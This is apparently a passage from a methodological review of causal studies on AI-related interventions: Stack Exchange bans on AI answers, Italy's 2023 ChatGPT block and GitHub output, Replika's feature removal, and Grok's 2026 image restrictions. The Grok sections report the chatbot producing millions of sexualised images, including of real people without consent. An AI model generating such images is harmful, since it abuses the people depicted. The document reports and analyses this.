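Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, also studied bans on AI-written answers in some of the network's communities, but found that the bans reduced the number of questions. The number of answers and the quality of both also fell. They argue that human answers, which were worse on average, replaced some of the banned ones, and that people then asked less because they expected fewer and worse answers. They also found fewer resolved questions, which is broadly consistent with the fall in prompt accepted answers.

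The disagreement over questions may come from the choice of communities. Ma and colleagues describe Wang and Zheng's data as dominated by Stack Overflow. Ma and colleagues' matched sample almost certainly excludes that site, because none of its communities received more than about 525 questions in a week. Small communities also count as much as large ones in their average. A ban could increase questions in a small arts community and reduce them on a huge programming site. The estimate for technical communities does not rule this out, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 24%.

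*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, studies only Stack Overflow, comparing it with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's users posted fewer questions and answers, but the answers were longer and received more votes. In a model that lets the effect vary with a user's reputation, the main coefficients were −0.007 weekly questions per user (standard error 0.003) and −0.082 weekly answers per user (standard error 0.041).

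The model for questions used more than 15 million observations from only two platforms. That many observations make each platform's average very precise, but they can't establish whether the platforms would have stayed on the same path without the ban. This is the main concern here, because the ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have taken more of their questions to ChatGPT from Stack Overflow than from Reddit, and the estimated effect of the ban would include that difference.

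Wang and Zheng's method, generalized synthetic control, can in principle handle such unequal responses. It estimates the influences shared by all communities over time, then uses each treated community's history before its ban to estimate how sensitive that community is to each influence. But a community's sensitivity to ChatGPT shows up only after ChatGPT's release, so communities that adopted bans early had very little history that could be used to estimate it.

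The difference in communities is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the opposite findings. Running both methods on the same communities, with and without Stack Overflow, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of communities.

### The case for matching on past outcomes

Several of the eight matching variables are past outcomes, including questions per day and answers per question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that matching on past outcomes could add bias, citing Ham and Miratrix, but report that formal tests supported including these variables.

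Under Ham and Miratrix's rule, an analyst should match when past outcomes are reliable enough relative to the change in a hidden trait's effect. To estimate reliability, *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* requires at least two outcome measurements from before the intervention and recommends using the two periods that seem most stable. With staggered bans, an analyst would apply the rule separately to each ban date, as Ham and Miratrix did for each year in Missouri.

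For the number of questions, it's unsurprising that the tests favoured matching. The communities range from almost no questions a week to more than 500, and this variation is much larger than the weekly noise. Averaging five weeks of counts gives a reliability of about 0.99 for a typical community, before allowing for the other matching variables. With reliability that high, regression to the mean adds very little bias.

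Finding two stable periods is harder. The matching data cover the four weeks before ChatGPT's release and the five days after, so the last readings may already reflect some of its effects. Ham and Miratrix also assume that treatment depends on lasting traits, but at least some moderators adopted bans because of what had just happened on their sites.

Even if the tests clearly favoured matching, the result would apply only to the *level* of past outcomes. Two communities can both get 15 questions a week while one is growing and the other is shrinking, so the tests do not show that the matched groups had similar trends.

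### Five weeks of history

Entropy balancing on trends requires a slope for each community here. The most relevant readings come from between ChatGPT's release and the ban, because they include the community's response to ChatGPT. A typical treated community had about five such readings, and the communities that adopted bans first had almost none.

Five weekly readings are too few. With 15 questions a week and the random variation described above, the slope of a line fitted to five weeks has a standard error of about 8% a week. Suppose communities' true trends vary with a standard deviation of 2% a week, which would be large if it continued for months. The reliability of the measured slopes is then

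$$r=\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.082^2}\approx 0.06.$$

Balancing these slopes would remove only about 6% of the bias caused by different trends. Even if the true trends varied by 5% a week, the reliability would be only 0.27. Real counts probably vary more than this calculation assumes, because questions often arrive in bursts.

Stack Exchange has years of earlier data, and a full year of weekly readings would raise the reliability to about 0.99 for trends that vary by 2% a week. But those readings predate ChatGPT, so they don't reflect people leaving communities for it. The analyst has to choose between precise slopes that omit ChatGPT's release, the most important recent event, and very noisy slopes that include it.

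A compromise would be to balance both the slope over the year before ChatGPT's release and the change in average weekly questions from the eight weeks before the release to the five weeks after. Averaging makes the change less sensitive to a single unusual week. For a community with 15 questions a week, the standard error of the change would be about 15%. If ChatGPT's early impact varied by 10% between communities, the change would have a reliability of about 0.32, which is still low but much better than 0.06.

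The analyst should also subtract the change over the same weeks of the previous year, because the period includes Christmas. This adds noise from the earlier year, which averaging several years would reduce.

### Overlap among the smaller communities

Overlap seems plausible for most of the 15 matched communities. After matching, Ma and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in the rate of AI-written answers, the number of discussions about AI, or the reputation of the users who posted AI-written answers. So some communities seem to have had similar problems without adopting a ban.

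A valid comparison is much less plausible for Stack Overflow, because no other community had a comparable number of questions and few had so many users who could take their questions to ChatGPT. The matching procedure excluded three of the 18 treated communities, and an analyst using entropy balancing should probably exclude Stack Overflow too. The estimate would then not cover the site where moderators faced the largest influx of AI-written answers.

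Overlap is harder to achieve when communities adopt bans on different dates, because the analyst needs new weights for each date. For example, a community that adopted its ban in March needs comparison communities with similar trends up to March. Many sets of weights would apply to only one or two treated communities.

Suppose a single treated community's slope is one standard deviation from the comparison average. If slopes are normally distributed, balancing on slope reduces the 85 comparison communities to an effective sample size of about 31. If the analyst instead balances on first differences, the four changes between five weekly readings, and each is one standard deviation from its average, the effective sample size drops below two, assuming the changes vary independently. Balancing on first differences is unrealistic here, even though it would better distinguish a temporary jump from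 steady growth.

With only 15 treated communities, the result is also sensitive to events unrelated to the bans. If the number of questions in one of them doubled because of a popular new television series, the treated group's average would rise by about 0.046 on the log scale, more than a third of the estimated effect. No choice of weights for the comparison communities can correct this.

### Persistence after ChatGPT's release

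Persistence requires that communities whose trends matched in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release would have kept matching for the next few months if none had banned AI-written answers. This seems doubtful, because ChatGPT affected communities unequally and its use was still spreading.

Xue, Wang and colleagues found in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* that the effects on questions were stronger among inexperienced users and varied systematically between topics. Burtch and colleagues (2024), whose results Ma and colleagues discuss, found that questions dropped significantly after ChatGPT's release in communities with weaker social ties, but not in those with stronger ones.

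Suppose two communities each lose 3% of their questions a week for five weeks, so their slopes match exactly. The treated community is losing beginners to ChatGPT, while members of the comparison community are away for Christmas. Over the next five weeks, the treated community keeps falling at the same rate and the comparison community recovers. Even if the ban did nothing, the estimated effect by the end would be about −0.30 on the log scale. If the communities' roles were reversed, it would be about +0.30. Either error is more than twice the size of the reported effect.

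A community's decision to ban AI-written answers may also be related to how it would have responded to ChatGPT without a ban. Communities whose members distrust AI are probably more likely to adopt a ban, and their members are probably less likely to start asking ChatGPT instead. The number of questions in these communities would then fall less than in similar communities even without a ban, which would make the ban seem to increase questions.

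Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing communities that had banned AI-written answers with communities that banned them later. The comparison is sensible because both groups were willing to adopt a ban, and the researchers report that their findings held. But it leaves very few communities, and those that acted early may have felt more strongly about AI or received more AI-written answers.

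They also found that the increase in questions was concentrated in communities where ChatGPT was less reliable. Two people rated its answers to 1,612 questions from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.4. In communities with below-median ratings, the bans raised questions by 0.224 (standard error 0.055), compared with 0.054 (0.064) in the others. This fits the idea that people valued a guarantee of human answers. It would also fit if members of the treated communities left for ChatGPT more slowly because they were especially quick to notice its mistakes.

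OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 was a further disturbance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as separate natural experiments in their study of question-and-answer communities. Trends that matched in December could have diverged in March because GPT-4 was more useful for some topics than for others. Ending the analysis before 14 March would avoid this problem but would exclude the last communities to adopt bans.

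These AI systems date from 2022 and 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. A ban in 2026 would remove much better answers, and people who dislike it would have much better alternatives elsewhere. The estimated effects therefore shouldn't be used to predict what a similar ban would do now.

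## Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI collected data unlawfully, did not tell people what data it collected and had no age check to keep children out, according to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*.

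OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. On 11 April, the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023) lists the conditions, which included a privacy notice, tools for correcting personal data and objecting to its use, and an age gate. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April (Chan, *OpenAI*, 2023), so the block lasted four weeks.

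A sudden national block suits difference-in-differences. Users had almost no time to prepare, and they all lost access at once, which avoids the problems of staggered adoption. The Garante acted over privacy, not in response to a peak or dip in the outcomes researchers later studied. People in neighbouring countries kept their access and lived under the same EU privacy law.

The main weakness is that only one country was treated. If anything else changed in Italy that week, the estimate includes its effect too, no matter how many Italians are in the data. The studies below calculate their standard errors as if each user were a separate case, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

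### Three estimates from GitHub

All three studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its public log records the time of each action on an open project, such as a commit (a saved change to the code) or a pull request (a proposed change to someone's project).

| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) | 8,193 | Austria, France | 2 workdays before, 2 after | Releases fell by about 50% among users with an affiliation |
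| *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 workdays before, 4 after | No clear overall change in output, but a rise of about 8% for newer accounts |
| *Beyond Code* (2025) | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Output fell by 6.4% during the block |

Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote the first two papers, and the 2024 paper replaces the earlier one. In 2023, they reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block began and then recovered. That estimate covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release. The block lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, with a standard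 error of 0.5, so the 95% interval for the relative fall runs from 9% to 91%.

About 960 of the Italian users had an affiliation, so the estimate amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users without an affiliation. Over the next three business days, the estimated effect on releases was close to zero. With so few releases, it is hard to distinguish a real drop and recovery from two unusual days.

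In their 2024 revision, Kreitmeir and Raschky counted users as productive on days when they committed code, published a release, or closed a pull request or an issue (a bug report or request). The share of productive users, about 23% on an average day, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Among accounts created in 2017 or later, it rose by 1.9 points (standard error 1.1). Project owners also accepted more of these users' changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing down less experienced programmers.

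Users with older accounts closed fewer issues, a fairly routine task. The daily share fell by 0.8 percentage points from about 2%, but the evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.11 after correcting for testing many outcomes. The corrected p-value for the rise in output among newer accounts was 0.18. Only the increase in accepted changes remained clearly significant after the correction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana, Gurbaxani and Nian) measures output as the total number of repositories (project folders), commits and pull requests each GitHub user created per week. During the block, Italian users produced 6.4% less than they otherwise would have, relative to matched users in France and Portugal. The paper infers from this drop that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. The quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently produced 15.2% less, while the changes for more experienced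 users were not significant.

### Why the answers differ

The two later studies disagree even about the direction of the effect on less experienced programmers. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short for software development, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. But they estimated a fall of 8.7% for the first week alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied almost the same days after the block, and their overall 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. The length of the window therefore can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

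The choice of outcome measure probably matters more. If one programmer goes from 20 commits to 16 and another goes from none to one, total commits fall by 15% but the share of active programmers doubles. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly totals depend heavily on the most active users, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts someone with one commit the same as someone with 20. Kreitmeir and Raschky still found a rise among newer accounts when they used the logarithm of the counts, but taking logarithms also reduces the influence of the heaviest users.

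The samples also differ. Everyone in the 2024 study was active on GitHub during the eight days it covers, whereas Bonabi and colleagues included anyone active during a 16-week period. Their "novices" are the newest quarter of users, compared with roughly the newest half in the 2024 study. The choice of comparison countries seems less important, since all three studies include France and the 2024 results were similar when Kreitmeir and Raschky left out any one country. Running both models on the same users would show which of these differences matters most.

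### Trends before the block

In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky relied mainly on graphs showing that Italian and other users published releases at similar rates in the four days before the announcement. In the 2024 version, they tested whether the daily differences between the groups were jointly zero in the week before the block, and could not reject this for any outcome among the newer accounts. A test on four days of data would miss most gradual divergence.

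Their placebo tests are more informative. They pretended that the block had started a week earlier, when the true effect was zero. Most estimates were small, but the measure of accepted changes fell by a statistically significant 0.7 points overall. The placebo's "after" week is the "before" week in the real analysis, so if Italians had unusually few changes accepted that week, some of the later increase may be regression to the mean. Among newer accounts, the placebo fall was 0.6 points and the later rise was 1.2, but both regressions include time trends, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

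The main regression lets Italy and the comparison countries follow separate linear trends over the eight days. Without these trends, the estimated rise in overall output nearly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 points, and becomes statistically significant. Eight days are too few to show which version is better.

Bonabi and colleagues had eight weeks of earlier data. They compared Italy's output relative to the matched group in each week with its level in the last week before the block:

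| Weeks before the block | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative output | 1.060 | 1.066 | 1.013 | 1.030 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 1 |

None of these ratios differs significantly from 1, and the researchers concluded that parallel trends held. But a line fitted to the ratios falls by about 1.1% a week. The midpoint of the block came six weeks after the midpoint of the earlier period, so if this drift had continued, it alone would have produced a fall of about 6.5%, enough to account for the entire estimated effect.

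If the drift had continued, Italian output in the four weeks after access returned would have been about 11% below its earlier average, but it was only 0.7% below. During the block, relative output averaged about 4% less than in the four weeks before and 5% less than in the four weeks after. A real fall of roughly that size seems more likely than a continuing drift, though an unrelated temporary dip in Italy would produce the same pattern.

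The same check is less favourable to the paper's claim that access increases knowledge sharing, which the researchers measured by code reviews, issue reports and discussions. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the block, but afterwards it was 9.6% higher than before it. People had access to ChatGPT both before and after the block, so access alone can't explain the difference. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that returning access freed up time for collaboration. Trends in Italy and the comparison countries may also have been diverging regardless of the block.

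### Using synthetic control to measure evasion

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor is a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Kreitmeir and Raschky had daily national figures on Google searches about VPNs and on Tor users in 25 EU countries. Because only one country was treated and they had no data on individuals, they used a form of synthetic control.

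In its basic form, synthetic control chooses weights $w_j$ for the untreated countries so that their weighted average follows the treated country's past as closely as possible:

$$\min_w\sum_{t<t_e}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

Here $Y_{1t}$ is Italy's figure on day $t$ and $Y_{jt}$ is country $j$'s. Suppose Italy's search index was 20, 24 and 22 on three days before the block. One country had 10, 12 and 14, and another had 30, 36 and 30. Giving each a weight of one half reproduces Italy's figures exactly. If the two countries' figures are 15 and 31 on a day after the block, the predicted figure for Italy is 23. If Italy's actual figure that day is 45, the estimated effect is 22.

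Kreitmeir and Raschky used generalized synthetic control, the more flexible version of the method that Wang and Zheng applied to the Stack Exchange bans. On the first working day of the block, VPN searches were 52 points (on a 100-point index) higher than predicted. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 10% (p = 0.039), while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

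The VPN search data are good evidence that some people tried to evade the block, but they don't measure how many programmers succeeded. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and the data cover all internet users in Italy.

### Weights for one country and for many users

Synthetic control chooses weights to match one treated unit's past outcome levels. It may give most countries no weight, and it usually can't match the level on every date exactly. Entropy balancing on trends gives every comparison user some weight and matches the treated users' average slope exactly, however much the two groups' levels differ.

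This difference matters because data on individual users is noisy. A country's search index averages over millions of people, so a match on its past levels may reflect real similarities. Matching individual programmers on their past levels would risk regression to the mean.

Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two approaches. It chooses weights $\omega_j$ that make the comparison units' past path run parallel to the treated group's, with a constant gap allowed, and adds a penalty that spreads the weights out. It also chooses weights $\lambda_t$ for the earlier dates, favouring those that best predict the comparison units' later outcomes. The estimate is then

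$$\Big(\bar Y_{1,\text{after}}-\sum_{t<t_e}\lambda_t\bar Y_{1t}\Big)-\sum_j\omega_j\Big(\bar Y_{j,\text{after}}-\sum_{t<t_e}\lambda_tY_{jt}\Big),$$

where $\bar Y_1$ is the treated group's average. The date weights could make a real difference to the 6.4% estimate. If they fell equally on the last four weeks before the block, the estimated fall would be about 4%, even with the comparison group unchanged.

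### Evasion as diluted treatment

Someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was in the treated group but didn't lose access. The average effect therefore mixes people who lost ChatGPT, people who evaded the block and people who had never used it. Let $s$ be the share of programmers who used ChatGPT and $e$ the share of those users who evaded the block. Let $L$ be the average effect of losing access, and $C$ the effect of the time and trouble of evading. If these groups are otherwise equally productive, the measured effect is

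$$s\,[(1-e)L+eC].$$

Suppose 40% of programmers used ChatGPT, a quarter of them evaded the block, and evading it did not reduce their output. Then 30% of programmers lost access, and a measured fall of 6.4% across all programmers would mean that the output of those who lost access fell by about 21%. Switching to other services, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, would also hide part of the effect of losing ChatGPT.

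Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion can only make their estimate too small. That is true if $C$ is zero, but setting up a VPN takes time. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the whole two-day fall in releases to people looking for ways around the block. If they were right, the fall reflected time lost to evasion rather than the value of ChatGPT.

To limit the effect of people evading the block, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only its first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN. But VPN searches jumped most on the first working day. The larger fall that week, 8.7%, could mean that fewer people had regained access, or that many were spending time trying to.

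A regulator who wants to know how the order affected Italian programmers should use the diluted estimate, because it includes the effect of evasion. For the same reason, it would be the wrong figure for predicting the effect of a block that nobody could evade. GitHub users state their location on their profiles, so using a VPN doesn't move them out of the Italian group. But a company that used internet addresses to assign users in its own logs to countries might count the same people as French, which would change both groups.

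### Overlap and persistence

Overlap is plausible here. Bonabi and colleagues had about 21,000 Italian users and 67,000 in France and Portugal, with similar experience and numbers of projects, so almost every Italian user probably had a French or Portuguese counterpart whose activity was rising or falling at a similar rate. But nobody has compared the distributions of slopes, and matching on past averages is no substitute for that comparison. Bonabi and colleagues' matching slightly widened the gap in average weekly commits before the block.

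Kreitmeir and Raschky's data cover far too few days before the block to estimate each user's slope. If a user has a 23% chance of being productive on any day, a slope fitted to four days has a standard error of about 19 percentage points a day from chance alone. However, GitHub's public records go back years, and about 17 weeks passed between ChatGPT's release and the block. If the weekly noise is similar, a slope fitted to 17 weeks has about one-fortieth of the error variance of a slope fitted to five weeks, the typical history in the Stack Exchange study. An analyst could fit the slopes to all of those 17 weeks except the last and use the last as the baseline.

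Persistence is easier to defend over a few days than over several weeks. If Italy was drifting by 1.1% a week relative to the comparison countries, the drift would bias a comparison between neighbouring weeks by only about 1%. Easter fell soon after the block began, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effects when they ran the same comparison before Easter 2022. However, people were busiest finding ways around the block in the first few days. By the time they had settled into working without ChatGPT, or with a VPN, Italy and the comparison countries had had several more weeks to diverge for other reasons.

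## Restrictions on all users at once: Replika in 2023 and Grok in 2026

Eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. Luka makes Replika, a companion chatbot that many people treat as a friend or partner. The regulator cited reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka changed the app worldwide, whereas OpenAI later responded to the ChatGPT order by blocking only Italy, which left programmers in France and Portugal as a comparison group. Luka removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, and the chatbot began to answer sexual messages with "let's change the subject" (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

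A change that reaches every user violates overlap, because $\Pr(A=1\mid\delta_i(t))=1$ whatever the user's pre-trend. This leaves no untreated users for an algorithm to weight. The analyst has to look for a comparison in another period, on another service, or in some part of the platform that the change missed.

### What Replika's users wrote on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues collected all archived posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names and searched them for phrases that suggest mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone". Such phrases appeared in 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13%) before 3 February and in 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) from that day on.

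That is a fivefold rise in the share. With only four posts in the earlier period, the size of the rise is very uncertain. If the posts were independent, the 95% interval would run from a 1.8-fold rise to about a 14-fold rise. Even so, the increase is hard to attribute to chance.

The researchers also checked whether users react this way every winter or to every update, by comparing the removal of erotic role-play with the same weeks of 2022 and with the weeks around a June 2023 update called Ask Replika. Both checks measured the share of posts that a language model rated as negative in tone, not mentions of mental health. That share rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It fell by 1 point in 2022 and by 4 points after Ask Replika, which gives difference-in-differences estimates of 12 and 15 points.

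These checks make it unlikely that a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates explains the result. They can't separate the effect of the removal from the effects of other events in the same weeks, including the Italian order and hostile press coverage. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish causation.

The content of the posts is better evidence than the timing. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a model had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the chatbot. They also read 100 posts on serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental-health struggles, but 32 of those blamed changes in Replika. So some users said the change had hurt them, although a keyword search probably overstates how many.

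The researchers also ran a randomised experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Some imagined an update that left their companion unchanged, and others imagined one that made it cold and uninterested in them. When the company offered no way back to the old version, mourning averaged 8 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 51 in the second. Random assignment provides a suitable comparison group, but only for reactions to an imaginary update.

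### Why posts are not a panel

Entropy balancing on trends needs a panel (repeated measurements of the same units). The Reddit data contain 12,793 posts by 3,784 users, an average of 3.4 posts each over two months. Someone who first posted on 5 February has no earlier trend to balance on. Recording zero posts for January doesn't help much, because that person could have been a satisfied customer with no reason to post or could have just heard of Replika in the news.

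The mix of people posting also changed. The communities went from 93 posts a day to 374, and even positive posts rose from 24 a day to 60. Suppose regular posters mention mental health in 0.1% of their posts, while people who post only when something upsets them do so in 1%. If regulars write 96.7% of posts before the change and 38.9% after it, the overall share goes from

$$0.967\times0.1\%+0.033\times1\%\approx0.13\%\quad\text{to}\quad0.389\times0.1\%+0.611\times1\%\approx0.65\%.$$

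These invented rates reproduce the whole reported increase, although neither kind of poster writes differently. The removal could still have caused distress in this example, since distress may have brought the occasional posters to Reddit. But we could not infer from the fivefold rise how much the average user's mental health had worsened.

An analyst could follow only the people who posted regularly in January. Each of them would have a slope, but people chosen for posting often in January would tend to post less in February even without the change. The sample would also miss most of the people who posted after the change. Luka's logs would be better, because they record how much people use the app whether or not they post about it. The logs would provide slopes for existing users but would still include no untreated users.

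A partial comparison group appeared seven weeks later. On 24 March, Luka let users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, with erotic role-play restored, but did not offer this to people who signed up in the first days of February. An analyst with access to the logs could balance the two groups' trends over the preceding weeks and compare the groups around 24 March.

Overlap seems likely for people who joined within a few days of the cutoff. Persistence is less certain, because some of the later arrivals may have joined out of a passing curiosity after reading about the controversy. The comparison would also estimate the effect of offering the feature again, which need not be the reverse of the effect of removing it. Users who had mourned a companion or cancelled a subscription might not return to how they were before.

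### Complaints that had already peaked

Other users had been asking for less sexual content. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of Replika and found 800 complaints that the chatbot had made unwanted sexual advances. These complaints peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews in December 2022 and fell substantially after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023.

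The restriction probably contributed to the fall in complaints, since it targeted the behaviour that people were complaining about. But the complaints had peaked before the restriction. They surged after Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September and peaked in December, when Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Some reviewers may have been reacting to a new feature, and such reactions often die down once the people who dislike the feature have left.

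The share could also have fallen because other reviews increased. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reviews in a month complain of harassment, or 3%. If another 2,000 reviews then complain about the loss of erotic role-play, the same 30 make up 1%. An analyst would need the monthly counts, and preferably the number of active users, to distinguish this from a real drop in harassment.

The findings from Reddit and Google Play can both be true, because the people who complained of unwanted advances were probably mostly different from those who grieved for a partner. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect on the treated would combine relief for some users with harm to others, and could be near zero even if both effects were large. Luka could estimate the two effects separately by grouping users by how they used the app before February.

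### Grok's restrictions, step by step

xAI restricted Grok in stages, and this offers more opportunities for comparison. The order of events matters for each of them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) dates the product changes, and press reports date the restrictions.

| Date | Event | Whom it reached |
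|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | The Grok account on X starts to generate images, then to edit them | X users |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X | X users |
| 31 December | The surge begins | |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image tools to subscribers | Free users on X |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | Everyone in those countries |
| 14 January | X restricts sexualised images of real people | All users on X, including subscribers |

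Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that image tools on X were at first free, with daily limits. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, so the daily average rose from about 35,000 to 490,000. Conger and colleagues report that the tools were restricted to paying users on 8 January, while Bloomberg Law reports that users encountered the restriction on 9 January.

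X therefore acted at or near the height of a craze, the reverse of Ashenfelter's dip. If the craze had been about to end on its own, with images returning to 35,000 a day, an analyst using a before-and-after comparison would attribute a drop of about 455,000 images a day to the restriction even if it had no effect.

The immediate effect of the limit is easier to establish. Crazes rarely end within an hour, so if X's logs show that free users' images stopped abruptly when the limit took effect, the limit almost certainly caused that drop. It is harder to estimate how many images the limit prevented afterwards, because that depends on how quickly the craze would have faded without it. Starting from 490,000 images a day, a craze that halved every two days would have produced about 1.7 million more in total, while one that held steady for a month would have produced 14.7 million.

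Matching on past trends does little to determine which of these was more likely, because two groups can show exactly the same rise even if the craze is about to end in only one of them. The same problem arose with the temporary and lasting jumps in flagged requests.

An analyst could balance the date of each user's first image request along with the slope, because users who started editing images on the same day, after seeing the same posts, may well tire of it at a similar rate. This still assumes that the craze would have lasted equally long in both groups.

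### Measurements that cannot be subtracted

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's public output was sexual. AI Forensics put the late-December share at 53%, according to Computer Weekly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The estimate by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology comes from more than a month later.

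| Counted by | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
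| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | About 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The four estimates from before the limit range from 41% to 85%, so subtracting the last figure from one of them would give an apparent effect of anywhere from 38 to 82 percentage points. Some of that range reflects the different days, but much of it must come from different definitions and samples.

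The estimates of volume also differ. If Oh's 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was making about 190,000 images a day. The nine-day average from Conger and colleagues is more than twice that. It seems unlikely that Oh just sampled a slow day, because X's head of product wrote on 6 January that the platform had just had the highest engagement in its history.

The Delft definition was much narrower than the others. A picture of a fictional character in a swimsuit could count as minimal attire, but the Delft figure includes only conversations in which someone asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied one. A model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations (5.3%), and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those (3.05% of the total). Excluding the 57 in which users said the picture was of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

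Another 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would have been about 5.8%. This is an extreme assumption, but deleted images may well have been abusive more often than average.

These shares are also a poor way to evaluate a filter because they include only images that Grok made, so a request that the filter refuses drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose users make 1,000 image requests, 400 of them abusive, and a filter blocks 390 of the abusive ones. The abusive share of the images made is then 10 out of 610, or 1.6%. The share would be the same if the filter blocked nothing but users lost interest and made only 10 abusive requests, along with the same 600 others. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst also needs data on the refused requests.

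The AI Forensics figures are the most comparable pair because the same organization produced both using the same definition. But most users lost access to the tools between the two samples. Suppose 60% of free users' images showed people in minimal attire but only 10% of subscribers' images did, and subscribers made 15% of all images. The overall share would be 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 10% = 52.5%. Removing the free users would lower it to 10% even with no content filter. The true difference between free users and subscribers was probably smaller, but nobody has published separate figures for them.

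The second AI Forensics sample also ends on the day X announced the wider restriction, so it can't show what happened afterwards. The Delft sample starts five weeks later and has no earlier period to compare with. Fontana and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell whether abuse had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Within their sample, the daily share was mostly in the low single digits but once exceeded 6%, so comparing two single days could suggest a large change where there was none.

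### Paying users between the two restrictions

From 9 January until the wider restriction on 14 January, only subscribers could still make images through the Grok account, so free users are the treated group and subscribers the comparison group. If the limit worked, free users' public images fell to about zero, and the only unknown is how many they would have made without it. Subscribers' images show how fast the craze was fading.

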